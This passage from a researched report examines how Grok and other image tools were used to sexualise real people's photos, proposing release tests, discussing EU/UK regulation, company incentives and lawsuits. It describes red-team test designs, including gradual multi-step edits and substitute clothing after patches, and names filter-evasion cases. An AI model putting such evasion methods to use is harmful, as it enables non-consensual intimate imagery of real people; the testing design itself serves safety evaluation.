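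The commissioner had recommended that xAI and X suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. In June the commissioner concluded that they had not yet shown that those measures worked. They did agree to give the commissioner quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards work, and to pay for an independent audit each year. The reports and audits are to cover the app and website, for which xAI has so far given no figures.

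## What tests before release could have caught

The audits xAI promised the Canadian commissioner will check Grok's safeguards long after people began using it to undress women. Tests before release could have exposed many of the failures in these cases, often at very little cost. They would have helped less against the tricks organised groups discovered, and hardly at all where a company already knew about the problem and released the product anyway.

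### Four groups of failures

The table sorts the main failures by what it would have taken to find them before release.

| How the company could have known | Failures |
|---|---|
| It knew before launch | Sora's opt-out rule for film characters; Muse Image's use of strangers' Instagram photos; the demand for undressing on X before the "Edit Image" button |
| A handful of ordinary requests | Gemini's historical pictures; women in underwear in Copilot Designer's car accidents; intimate "selfies" from Meta's celebrity chatbots; the topless video of Taylor Swift; Nano Banana Pro's false news pictures |
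| A large adversarial test | Josh McDuffie's wording for Image Creator; the 4chan group's ways around Microsoft Designer's filters; Mindgard's altered prompt for ChatGPT |
| A rehearsal in the real setting | Sexualised edits posted under women's own photos on X; insulting videos of dead celebrities in Sora's public feed |

Staff at OpenAI and Meta chose the rules for Sora and Muse Image, so nobody there needed a test to discover them. X is a less clear case, because its managers had good reason to know that people were asking Grok to undress women, but a test could still have shown how often the new button would do it.

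Some failures could go in more than one row. OpenAI had warned about sexualised women, so Microsoft arguably knew about the underwear problem, but it had to test its own tool to learn whether the problem remained. The bikini edits that people made with ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2025 are too uncertain to place, because a bikini is an ordinary request but the known cases came from people practised at evading filters.

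A tester who looks at one picture at a time can miss harm that depends on where the picture appears. An edit that shortens a woman's dress might pass as fashion in a private chat. When @Grok posts the same edit under her own photo because a stranger asked for it, she and her followers see it, and other users learn that such requests work. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* adds that X's recommender system could spread the picture further. Staff could test for this by posting photos of themselves in a closed copy of the site while colleagues play strangers who want to humiliate them.

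### How many requests are enough

Reuters' January test shows how little work it can take to find a serious failure. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests for sexualised pictures, leaving about 18% unfulfilled. At that rate, the chance that it would fulfil none of five independent requests is (10/55)⁵, or about one in 5,000. Even at the lower compliance rate that Reuters found two weeks later, the chance is only about one in 270.

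This works only if the requests are independent. If Grok always complied for 82% of photos and never for the rest, five requests with the same photo would all fail 18% of the time, so a tester should vary the people, photos and wording. Reuters ran its test after xAI had begun its repairs, so Grok's compliance rate before the December launch may have been different.

Testing a handful of forbidden requests can expose a terrible safeguard, but it cannot show that a safeguard is good. A product that fulfils 45% of such requests will still refuse five in a row about one time in 20.

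Rare faults take far more testing to find. If a product fulfils one forbidden request in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, because the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 requests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. OpenAI has already run automated image tests with thousands of conversations, so this is practical for a large company. Noticing one suggestive picture among 3,000 is harder, especially if the automatic grader misses the same kinds of picture as the product's own filter.

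The two faults also do very different amounts of harm. If users made 200,000 forbidden requests a day, the product would make about 164,000 forbidden pictures a day at the rate Reuters found, and 200 at a rate of one in 1,000. That number of requests is plausible, since The New York Times' estimate of 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days also comes to 200,000 a day, although not all of those broke a rule.

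In this example, a company that fixed the common fault and missed the rare one would prevent more than 99% of the forbidden pictures. Its product would still make about 6,000 a month, and each might show a real person. Testing before release therefore can't replace monitoring after launch, but the easiest tests catch the faults that cause most of the forbidden pictures.

### Why a share of conversations is not a compliance rate

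These calculations need a compliance rate, the share of abusive requests that the product fulfills, and most published figures on Grok measure something else. The Delft researchers confirmed abuse in 3% of the conversations in which @Grok made a picture, which does not mean that Grok fulfilled 3% of abusive requests.

The share of generated pictures that are abusive doesn't show how often a product refuses abusive requests, because a refused request leaves no picture to count. If 10,000 conversations a day on a platform end in a picture and 300 of those pictures are abusive, the abusive share is 3%. It is 3% whether users made 300 forbidden requests and the product fulfilled them all, or made 30,000 and it refused 99%. The share would also fall if more people asked for harmless pictures, even with the safeguards unchanged.

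The share helps measure how much abuse people encounter on a platform. To judge the safeguard, a researcher needs to know how many forbidden requests it refused, which usually only the company can see. X's statement that its measures halved "unwanted sexual content violations" has the same weakness, because X did not report how many people had tried. The statistics that xAI and X must give the Canadian commissioner every quarter will be much more informative if they include refused requests.

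### A release test for photo editing

Outside researchers can also measure compliance by making the requests themselves. Yang and colleagues' benchmark is a good starting point because it varied the photo and the instruction separately, which showed how heavily Google's and OpenAI's filters relied on the words of the instruction. A release test for nudification would have to add photos of real people, multi-step conversations, and a pass mark.

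The company first has to write down what counts as a failure. A workable rule is that the product must not make a real person's clothes more revealing or their pose more sexual. A company could choose a looser rule, such as one that allows swimwear, but without a written rule the graders will probably look for nudity and pass nearly everything that women on X complained about.

The test photos should show adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the specific edits and to who will see them. Using strangers' photos from the internet would be easier but would repeat the abuse. Ding and colleagues note that some deepfake research has itself used nude images without consent. Testing on strangers' photos could also be a crime. Since 6 February, UK law has prohibited creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications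 regulator.

The volunteers need to be varied. DeepNude, the undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on women. A modern editor is less limited, but its filters may still work better for some bodies, skin colours or styles of dress than for others. For example, a classifier that measures how much clothing an edit removes may not work equally well on a sari and a ski suit.

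Unlike the Reuters requests, most of these should not specify whether the person consented. Testers should include both plain and indirect requests and record the proportions, because a single average over easy and hard requests is difficult to interpret.

The testers also need staged conversations in which each step changes the clothes or pose only slightly. A product that compares each picture with the previous one might approve every step, so graders should compare the final picture with the original photo. The whole conversation counts as one test, since its steps are not independent. A separate set of permitted edits, such as putting someone in a winter coat or a wedding suit, would measure over-refusal, so that a product could not pass by refusing everything.

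Each place where people can use the editor needs its own test. For Grok, that means testing the public replies, the chat tab in X, the app and website, and any version for outside developers, using both free and paid accounts. Testing only the public replies would have missed the worst material. Bouchaud, citing WIRED, noted that people had used Grok Imagine to make material far more explicit than what @Grok posted on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

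The company then sets a threshold before anyone sees the results. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the product fulfils fewer than 1% of the forbidden requests in each place. About 300 requests without a failure would be enough, or about 470 with one failure. Testing five places would take at least 1,500 requests, which a small team could check by hand. If the company sets the threshold after seeing the results, whoever wants to launch can argue that 4% is close enough.

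A one percent threshold may be too lenient. With 200,000 forbidden requests a day, it would allow up to 2,000 forbidden pictures. A product that large should have a stricter threshold and a larger test, or start with fewer users and no public replies.

After every patch, the team should repeat the test in all of these places with new requests, because a filter that engineers have adjusted to the old requests will look better than it is. The new requests should include close substitutes for whatever the patch blocked. After xAI blocked bikinis, @Grok still made images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which a tester who tried other tight or skimpy clothes would have noticed quickly.

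### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Companies cannot use this method to test for CSAM, because US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such material and has no general exception for companies testing their own products. A tester who asks an image model for CSAM and gets it may have committed that crime. The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling protects some purely synthetic pictures, but a tester cannot know in advance whether the result will be obscene or show an identifiable child.

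Prosecutors might well choose not to charge a careful safety team, but the team would be relying on their goodwill. There is a narrow legal defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them, but it is little help to a tester who has to make 3,000 requests.

In November 2025 the British government tried to remove this obstacle by announcing an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can make CSAM. Without such permission, British testers run a similar legal risk, and the foundation mostly has to wait until the images appear online. As announced, the scheme allowed testing but did not require it, so companies could decline to take part. British permission also does not protect anyone from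 prosecution in the United States, where all five companies have their headquarters.

Developers can still learn a lot from proxy tests. They can send forbidden requests to the input filter with the image model disconnected, to see how the filter responds without generating a picture. With parents' permission, they can upload ordinary photos of children and check whether the product recognises a child. If the product is supposed to refuse every edit to such a photo, they can test that by asking for a different raincoat. Researchers can also use a harmless stand-in for the forbidden picture, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses.

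Proxy tests usually examine one safeguard at a time, but several safeguards can fail on the same request. Suppose an input filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and an output classifier misses 10% of forbidden pictures. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.5% of forbidden requests. If every request that gets past the filter also produces a picture that gets past the classifier, both miss 5%, ten times as many. So although a bad result in a proxy test is a clear warning, a good result is only moderate evidence that the complete product is safe.

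The legal risk is a fair reason for having little direct evidence about CSAM, but it does not excuse failing to test edits of adults, who can consent to the tests. A product that reliably refused to sexualise photos of real people would also have stopped many of the pictures of children on X, even when it misjudged their age.

### The duty to assess risk in the EU

Two laws already required X to consider such problems before making major changes. One of them, the EU's Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, both every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. The Act does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark.

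In its third annual report, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, X (2025) described how it followed these rules. It said that all products went through safety checks before release and that it had a process for identifying features with a critical impact. It also recognised that the spread of generative AI made illegal AI pictures more likely, and that people might post them on X.

X rated the remaining risk from CSAM as low and the risk from gender-based violence as medium. The gender-based violence category included non-consensual nudity and the use of someone's likeness without permission. X acknowledged that it had "no proactive enforcement" against non-consensual nudity. It had connected its systems to StopNCII, a hash-matching service for intimate pictures, but this does not help against a picture that Grok has just made.

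X estimated each harm's likelihood mainly from the number of posts and accounts it had acted against, and its reach partly from users' reports. That method works badly for a new feature, which has no history. It also undercounts abuse that moderators tolerate. In 2025, X told a woman that a Grok edit putting her in a bra did not break its rules, so her case would not have added to its count of violations.

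*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that none of X's first three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. Suzanne Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok for a forthcoming study. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. No regulator has yet ruled on her conclusion.

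The omission matters most in the third report. Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, so there was much less to assess in the 2023 and 2024 reports. The third report covered the spring of 2025, when people were openly using @Grok to undress women. In that report, X described AI-made abuse as a general trend, although its own site was supplying one of the tools.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over the risks of adding Grok's features, which it said "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks, and whether X sent it a special report on them before releasing the features, as the Digital Services Act requires for features with a critical impact. The second question is fairly easy to settle because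 the Commission knows what it received, although X could argue that the features did not have such an impact. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the articles X may have broken, which cover risk assessment, reduction and reporting.

The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, X acknowledged in its 2026 report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated such imagery mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to X. That emphasis is strange given Grok's millions of public pictures in January.

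Vergnolle's article was published the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. She asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it already had. In this case, the older duty had one clear advantage in that it applied before anyone made a picture.

### The British investigation and its limits

Britain's Online Safety Act contains a similar duty. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk that people will use them to share illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. They must update the assessment before any significant change to the service, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act. The duty was already in force when @Grok began editing photos in about April 2025, and well before the December button. Ofcom would have to decide whether each of these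 was a significant change.

The public can't check whether X made these assessments. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, explains that platforms must complete an assessment but have to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks. X's EU reports are public, though X has removed many of the numbers.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography although X had not verified that the users were adults. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from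 pornography without making any findings on them.

The case now concerns X's duties on illegal content, including its risk assessment. By 14 October, Ofcom had made no findings on these either, and it planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

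The Act covers much less of what happens in Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the rules generally do not apply to pictures it makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with others on the service. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok, although it was considering a case about age checks for pornography there. British law therefore required an assessment for the public replies, which xAI repaired first, but its requirements were much weaker for the private products, where people made the more explicit pictures.

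### Frontier safety frameworks

Large AI companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for in their most powerful models and the precautions those abilities require. In their 2025 frameworks, the five companies did not list image abuse among the dangers they tracked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could improve itself. Microsoft and Meta also concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and xAI added loss of control over AI.

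OpenAI reserved its framework for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even millions of sexualised pictures do not meet that standard. Companies reasonably handle them separately, through usage policies and ordinary safety tests. But the frameworks commit companies to having adequate precautions before releasing a dangerous model, while image tests often carry no such public commitment. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported failure rates for ChatGPT's image model without stating what rate would have delayed the launch.

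### Is this hindsight?

The right test is easy to pick once everyone knows what went wrong. Before a launch, a safety team has limited time and a long list of possible abuses, and it doesn't yet know which ones will matter. Critics notice the request that the team missed without considering the thousands it tried.

The difficulty of prediction is a fair defence of some of the companies' failures. Microsoft could not have predicted the exact wording that McDuffie or the 4chan group would find. Nobody at xAI could have known how far the craze for bikini pictures would spread after Musk joined in. Google also deserves some allowance for Gemini's historical pictures, because OpenAI could learn from that mistake when it tested its own model a year later.

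The defence is much weaker for sexual pictures of real people. Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. By 2025 the companies had also written their own rules on such pictures, so they could check their products against those rules without having to predict the abuse. Google's policy covered non-consensual intimate imagery, xAI's banned pornographic likenesses, and Meta's staff had written down how its chatbot should answer a request for a topless Taylor Swift.

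The laws on risk assessment do not require perfect foresight either. MediaLaws argues that the decisive question under the Digital Services Act is whether the risks were foreseeable and the company adequately dealt with them before large-scale release, not whether the company could have avoided every harmful picture. xAI probably could not have predicted that Grok would post 4.4 million pictures in nine days. But if its testers had found that Grok fulfilled most requests to sexualise a real person's photo, they would not have needed to predict how many people would make such requests.

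## Why the companies loosened their safeguards

A company that expects people to abuse its image product can still decide that the drawbacks of stronger safeguards are too great. Five things could explain that decision in these cases: competition for users, a brand built on having fewer limits, a sincere belief that refusals had gone too far, understaffing and haste, and technical difficulty. These explanations overlap, but they predict different things.

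### What each explanation predicts

If competition was the main cause, companies should have relaxed whichever limits kept customers away, and those that had fallen behind should have relaxed them most. The brand explanation, that a company sells itself on having few limits, applies to fewer companies. Such a company would advertise that it makes images its rivals refuse to make, and would be slow to add filters that made its product more like theirs.

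A company that sincerely believed it was refusing too many requests would explain its new rules in public, measure needless refusals, and keep its safeguards against images that could hurt a real person. If thin staffing was the cause, there should be failures that nobody chose, such as faults that an afternoon of testing would have found and complaints that reached no one. If the problem was mainly technical, companies that tried equally hard should have failed on the same difficult requests.

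The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits. It leaves out Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures because they did not result from Google loosening its safeguards.

| Case | Competition | Brand | Belief about refusals | Staffing and haste | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's image generator, 2023–24 | Some | Little | Little | Strong | Some |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Some | Little | Strong | Little | Some |
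| Gemini photo editing, 2025 | Some | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Meta's celebrity chatbots, 2025 | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Sora's launch rules, 2025 | Strong | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Grok, 2024–26 | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Little |

"Little" sometimes means only that there is little public evidence. Nobody outside Google knows how many people tested Nano Banana, for example.

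OpenAI's March 2025 rules are the strongest evidence that a company sincerely believed in loosening its safeguards, since Joanne Jang defended them publicly and OpenAI published its rate of wrongful refusals. The belief also suited OpenAI's interests, because looser rules made ChatGPT more attractive. But OpenAI still disallowed some popular uses, such as editing photos of children, that a company interested only in growth would probably have allowed.

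Technical difficulty explains some of the bikini edits that people made with ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2025, but the obstacle was not permanent. By July 2026, both chatbots refused NPR's plain request for such an edit, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). xAI had made its own task harder by allowing adult content.

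### Staffing as a choice

Grok fits three of the explanations well, and they are hard to separate. The staffing problem went beyond xAI's small safety team, because X had also cut the team of engineers who built its systems against spam and illegal content. That engineering team had more than 100 people before Musk bought the company in 2022. It was down to fewer than 20 when X laid off half of them, according to Wayt, in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*.

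Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, thought the company was moving too quickly to give safety testing enough weight, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his law firm, Sanford Heisler, he alleges that xAI retaliated against him for advocating safeguards. His warnings covered discrimination and information about weapons, so the suit is only indirect evidence about the image tools, and no court has yet tested his claims.

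But companies decide how many safety staff to hire. In early 2026, 35 attorneys general reminded xAI that it was "investing tens of billions of dollars" in AI and told it to devote enough resources to preventing abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. Still, by June the safety team had shrunk below the six or so members it had in late 2025, according to Lee's *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information.

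A former xAI employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. "Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since Grok did refuse some requests, and people who leave a company unhappy may remember it at its worst. But if the employee was right about Musk, the thin staffing resulted mostly from his belief and the company's brand.

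### Usage after the launches

Every company had reason to think a good image tool would bring in users. Six days after OpenAI released its new image model in March 2025, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the past hour. Three days later Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures with it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July 2025 and 650 million in October, after the release of Nano Banana.

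xAI's models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from SpaceX's share-offering documents that Lee cites. OpenAI's 3 billion pictures a week in September 2026 come to about 13 billion a month. The comparison probably flatters Grok, because Grok Imagine can make dozens of pictures from one request.

These figures measure different things, so they don't show which launch was most successful, but they do show that ChatGPT and Gemini attracted huge numbers of users while forbidding sexual pictures of real people. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that AI companies were trying to show that their user bases were growing and that people would pay for their products. That pressure better explains why companies hurried to release photo editing than why one of them let its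 editor undress people in photos.

Critics of xAI put the most weight on the rise in downloads during the scandal. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Grok also entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store, after ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT. Musk boasted about the rankings on X while the criticism mounted.

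The timing doesn't prove that weak safeguards caused the rise. The scandal made Grok news around the world, and some people presumably installed the app out of curiosity. The "Edit Image" button was also new and had many harmless uses. People also install apps on new phones they get at Christmas, but this would have helped Grok's rivals too, so it doesn't explain why Grok overtook other apps.

xAI's first repair may itself have increased downloads. The paywall covered public replies but not the separate app, so anyone who wanted to continue without paying had a new reason to install it.

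Daily figures would help to separate these causes, especially if they showed how downloads changed in each country after each fix and whether new users stayed. If downloads had dropped as soon as a filter began to work, while news coverage stayed as heavy, weak safeguards would be a more likely cause. Even then, the figures would only show what attracted people in January, and xAI could have had other reasons for its decisions in December.

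### Adult content on Grok

The Information's June 2026 report is better evidence of what Grok's users wanted. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic pictures and videos, adult role-play and similar material. Lee reports that even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornography, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

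The estimate comes from two unnamed people and measures traffic rather than users, and a few people can make thousands of requests. It also combines written role-play and pictures of invented adults with abuse of real people. But if it is roughly right, xAI had a strong commercial reason not to ban adult content altogether, which OpenAI and Google did for pictures.

Demand for such pictures had been visible elsewhere for years. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined more than 40 million images on CivitAI, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make. The paper found that the share with adult content rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. People tend to gather on such sites when the big chatbots refuse their requests, so the figures do not represent everyone who makes AI pictures.

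A ban on sexual edits of real people would have hurt xAI's business much less than a ban on all adult content. It would still have annoyed some paying customers, because the filter would sometimes have mistaken an invented woman for a real one.

xAI could have acted even more cheaply on the public replies. At the first quarter's average rate, its models would have made nearly 3 billion images in nine days. The 4.4 million that @Grok posted on X in the worst nine days of the scandal were about 0.15% of that. Turning off photo editing in public replies would therefore have barely reduced xAI's output, though it would have removed a very effective advertisement.

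### A worked example with two companies

A company may also loosen its safeguards mainly because it fears that a rival will. As an invented example, suppose that companies A and B each make a profit of $10 million a month when both have strict safeguards. If one loosens alone, it takes $5 million of the other's profit. Loosening also leads to complaints, lost advertisers and repairs, which cost a company $6 million if it loosens alone, because critics have only one target, and $3 million if both loosen.

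| Invented monthly profits in $ millions | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 9 |
| A loose | A 9, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

If A is sure that B will stay strict, A should stay strict too, since 10 is more than 9. If A is sure that B will loosen, A should follow, since 7 is more than 5. Usually A isn't sure, so let *p* be the probability that B loosens. A can expect 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 10 − 5*p* from staying strict, and 9(1 − *p*) + 7*p* = 9 − 2*p* from loosening. Loosening is better when *p* is more than one third.

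So A may loosen even if it thinks B will probably stay strict. B can reason the same way, and each then earns 7 when it could have earned 10.

A shared rule solves this problem if each company trusts that the other will obey it, because *p* then falls below a third. In this example, even a public promise might be enough.

Liability instead makes loose safeguards more expensive. Suppose a company with loose safeguards faces a 10% chance each month of having to pay $30 million in damages, an average of $3 million a month. A would then earn $6 million instead of $9 million from loosening alone, and $4 million instead of $7 million if both companies loosened. Staying strict would now be better for A whatever B does. Any average liability above $2 million a month has this effect, because A can gain at most $2 million by loosening in the original table.

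Promises are much weaker if critics don't single out the first company to loosen. If loosening alone also costs only $3 million, A earns $12 million by loosening and $10 million by staying strict. Each company then has a reason to break its promise, even if it trusts the other to keep its own. Liability above $2 million would still change that choice.

The table leaves out the harm to the people in the pictures. The companies don't pay for that harm unless a court or regulator makes them, so a choice that maximises their combined profit could still be bad for everyone else.

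### Why rivals did not follow xAI

Competition did not lead every company to loosen its safeguards in January 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request in Reuters' test while Grok was climbing the app charts. OpenAI's rules against sexual fakes of real people don't seem to have held back its growth, since people were making 4 billion pictures a week with its models by November.

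The example can produce this result if a scandal would cost one company more than the other. Suppose it would cost B $8 million whatever A does, because B sells to schools and large businesses. If A loosens, B earns $5 million by staying strict and only $2 million by loosening too. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have many business customers, which probably made them more cautious. xAI had fewer such customers to lose and a brand that benefited from being different.

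Competition seems to explain more about which limits the other companies relaxed. OpenAI and Google allowed pictures of public figures, Sora initially let people use film characters, and Meta briefly let users put strangers from Instagram in their pictures. All of these had obvious popular uses. The companies kept their written bans on explicit sexual pictures of real people, even when they enforced them badly.

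A company that tries to win users with sexual content also has to compete with free models that have no working limits. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared how often video models came up in adult and ordinary discussions on Reddit in November 2025. Grok's share of the adult discussions was 0.58 times its share of the ordinary ones. For Wan, a downloadable model from Alibaba, the ratio was 1.39. The data predate the scandal and cover adult content in general, not NCII specifically.

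These free models give companies an excuse for weak safeguards, since anyone they refuse can go elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues reject that argument because extra effort puts some people off. One allegation in a class action against xAI supports them. According to the complaint, a Wyoming man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of his stepdaughter from a single childhood photo. Her lawyer told NPR that investigators said he had chosen Grok because it was more responsive than other models. If so, the other products' refusals had some effect, but Grok's weaker safeguards undid it.

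### Stability AI's filter in 2022

Stability AI faced a similar choice about sexual content three years before the Grok scandal. The start-up makes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that people can download and modify. In November 2022, it removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, its founder, Emad Mostaque, said an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual content because users would combine them.

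Many users were furious, and some accused the company of censorship. Fortune (2022) noted that version 2.0 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating particular artists, so it is hard to know how much of the anger was about nudity.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company wrote, "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters". It said that the new filter still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer harmless images, and that the model was better at anatomy and hands. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes the new threshold as "much more lenient".

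Both competition and a sincere wish to correct an overly strict filter could explain this change. Stability AI was clearly responding to unhappy users, but it also had a technical reason, since a model trained on too few pictures of people draws them badly. OpenAI relaxed its training filters for DALL·E 3 partly for a similar reason.

What the company did next is less clear, but Kamachee and colleagues think it went back to training on adult content with SDXL, released in July 2023. On CivitAI they found 37,075 modified models tagged as adult for the 1.x versions, 186 for the 2.x versions and 19,015 for SDXL. These counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because hardly anyone was modifying the 2.x versions for any purpose. Their ratios of adult to ordinary models imply about 75,000 ordinary models for 1.x and only about 900 for 2.x. The ratio fell from 0.49 for 1.x to 0.20 for 2.x, then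 rose to 0.69 for SDXL, which is a substantial change but much smaller than the change in the counts.

It is uncertain whether Stability AI deliberately brought adult content back with SDXL. The company did not disclose the model's training data, and *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that SDXL produced fewer sexually explicit images than earlier versions. Both this and the previous finding could be correct, since the previous one concerns what people built from SDXL rather than the original model's own images.

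That uncertainty now matters in court. In July 2026, lawyers for the class action against xAI added Stability AI as a defendant. One of them, Annika Martin, told NPR that Stability AI had removed its safeguards for profit once it realised that nobody wanted the safer model. The company replied that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority.

Stability AI also could not make its existing users accept a stricter filter. People who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1.5, which was already on their computers. The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini run their models on their own servers, so they can tighten the filter for everyone at once, and users can escape it only by moving to a competitor.

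### Lawsuits against xAI

Few of these costs were certain when xAI released its image tools. They are much more concrete now, though courts have not yet decided most of the claims.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to promote a product that lagged behind its rivals, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also accused the companies of falsely promoting Grok's safety while failing to protect people (Virginia Attorney General, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). The company blamed users for deliberately getting around its protections.

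Virginia's evidence includes xAI's published instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. If xAI wrote those instructions, thin staffing is a poor explanation for that part of Grok's behaviour. The instructions do not prove that xAI wanted pictures of children. Adults often call women girls, and a developer worried about needless refusals might write something similar, but it was reckless to do so for a product that allowed sexual content.

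Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). That claim matters more for other companies because they cannot avoid it just by making fewer promises.

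The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. A thousand violations would cost up to $2.5 million in Virginia or $25 million in Oregon, which SpaceX could easily afford. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately, and the total will depend on whether the court agrees. A court order to change the product could matter more than the penalties.

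Baltimore had sued in March, also under a consumer protection law (*Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*, 2026). The city asks for penalties, an order to stop the alleged practices, compensation for consumers and the surrender of profits. It argues that the January paywall did not remove the danger and that the companies broke their own rules through Grok.

Victims have brought class actions. One began in March with three Tennessee teenagers whose photos a man had turned into CSAM, and two more plaintiffs joined in July. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that the man used an outside app running on xAI's technology, and that xAI profited by licensing Grok to such apps. If proved, this would make xAI's repairs to its own products seem less adequate, because some of the abuse was happening in other companies' apps.

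Adults have sued too. One woman alleges that X refused to remove a deepfake of her and that xAI chose to profit from demand for humiliating sexual images, according to Tech Policy Press. xAI has asked a federal judge in San José to halt a proposed class action by four people while it tries to move the case to Texas, KQED reported in *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

### What SpaceX told investors

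SpaceX had to describe such risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. It wrote in its *S-1/A*, an amended offering document, that the "Spicy" setting in Grok Imagine and an "Unhinged" voice setting presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It listed investigations, class actions, the possible removal of its apps from Apple's and Google's stores, and the loss of access to some markets. Indonesia and Malaysia had already announced temporary bans on Grok in January.

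Companies list many risks in these documents to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that a company does not necessarily expect every listed risk to occur. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reported that SpaceX also reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, but that sum was not only for cases about Grok.

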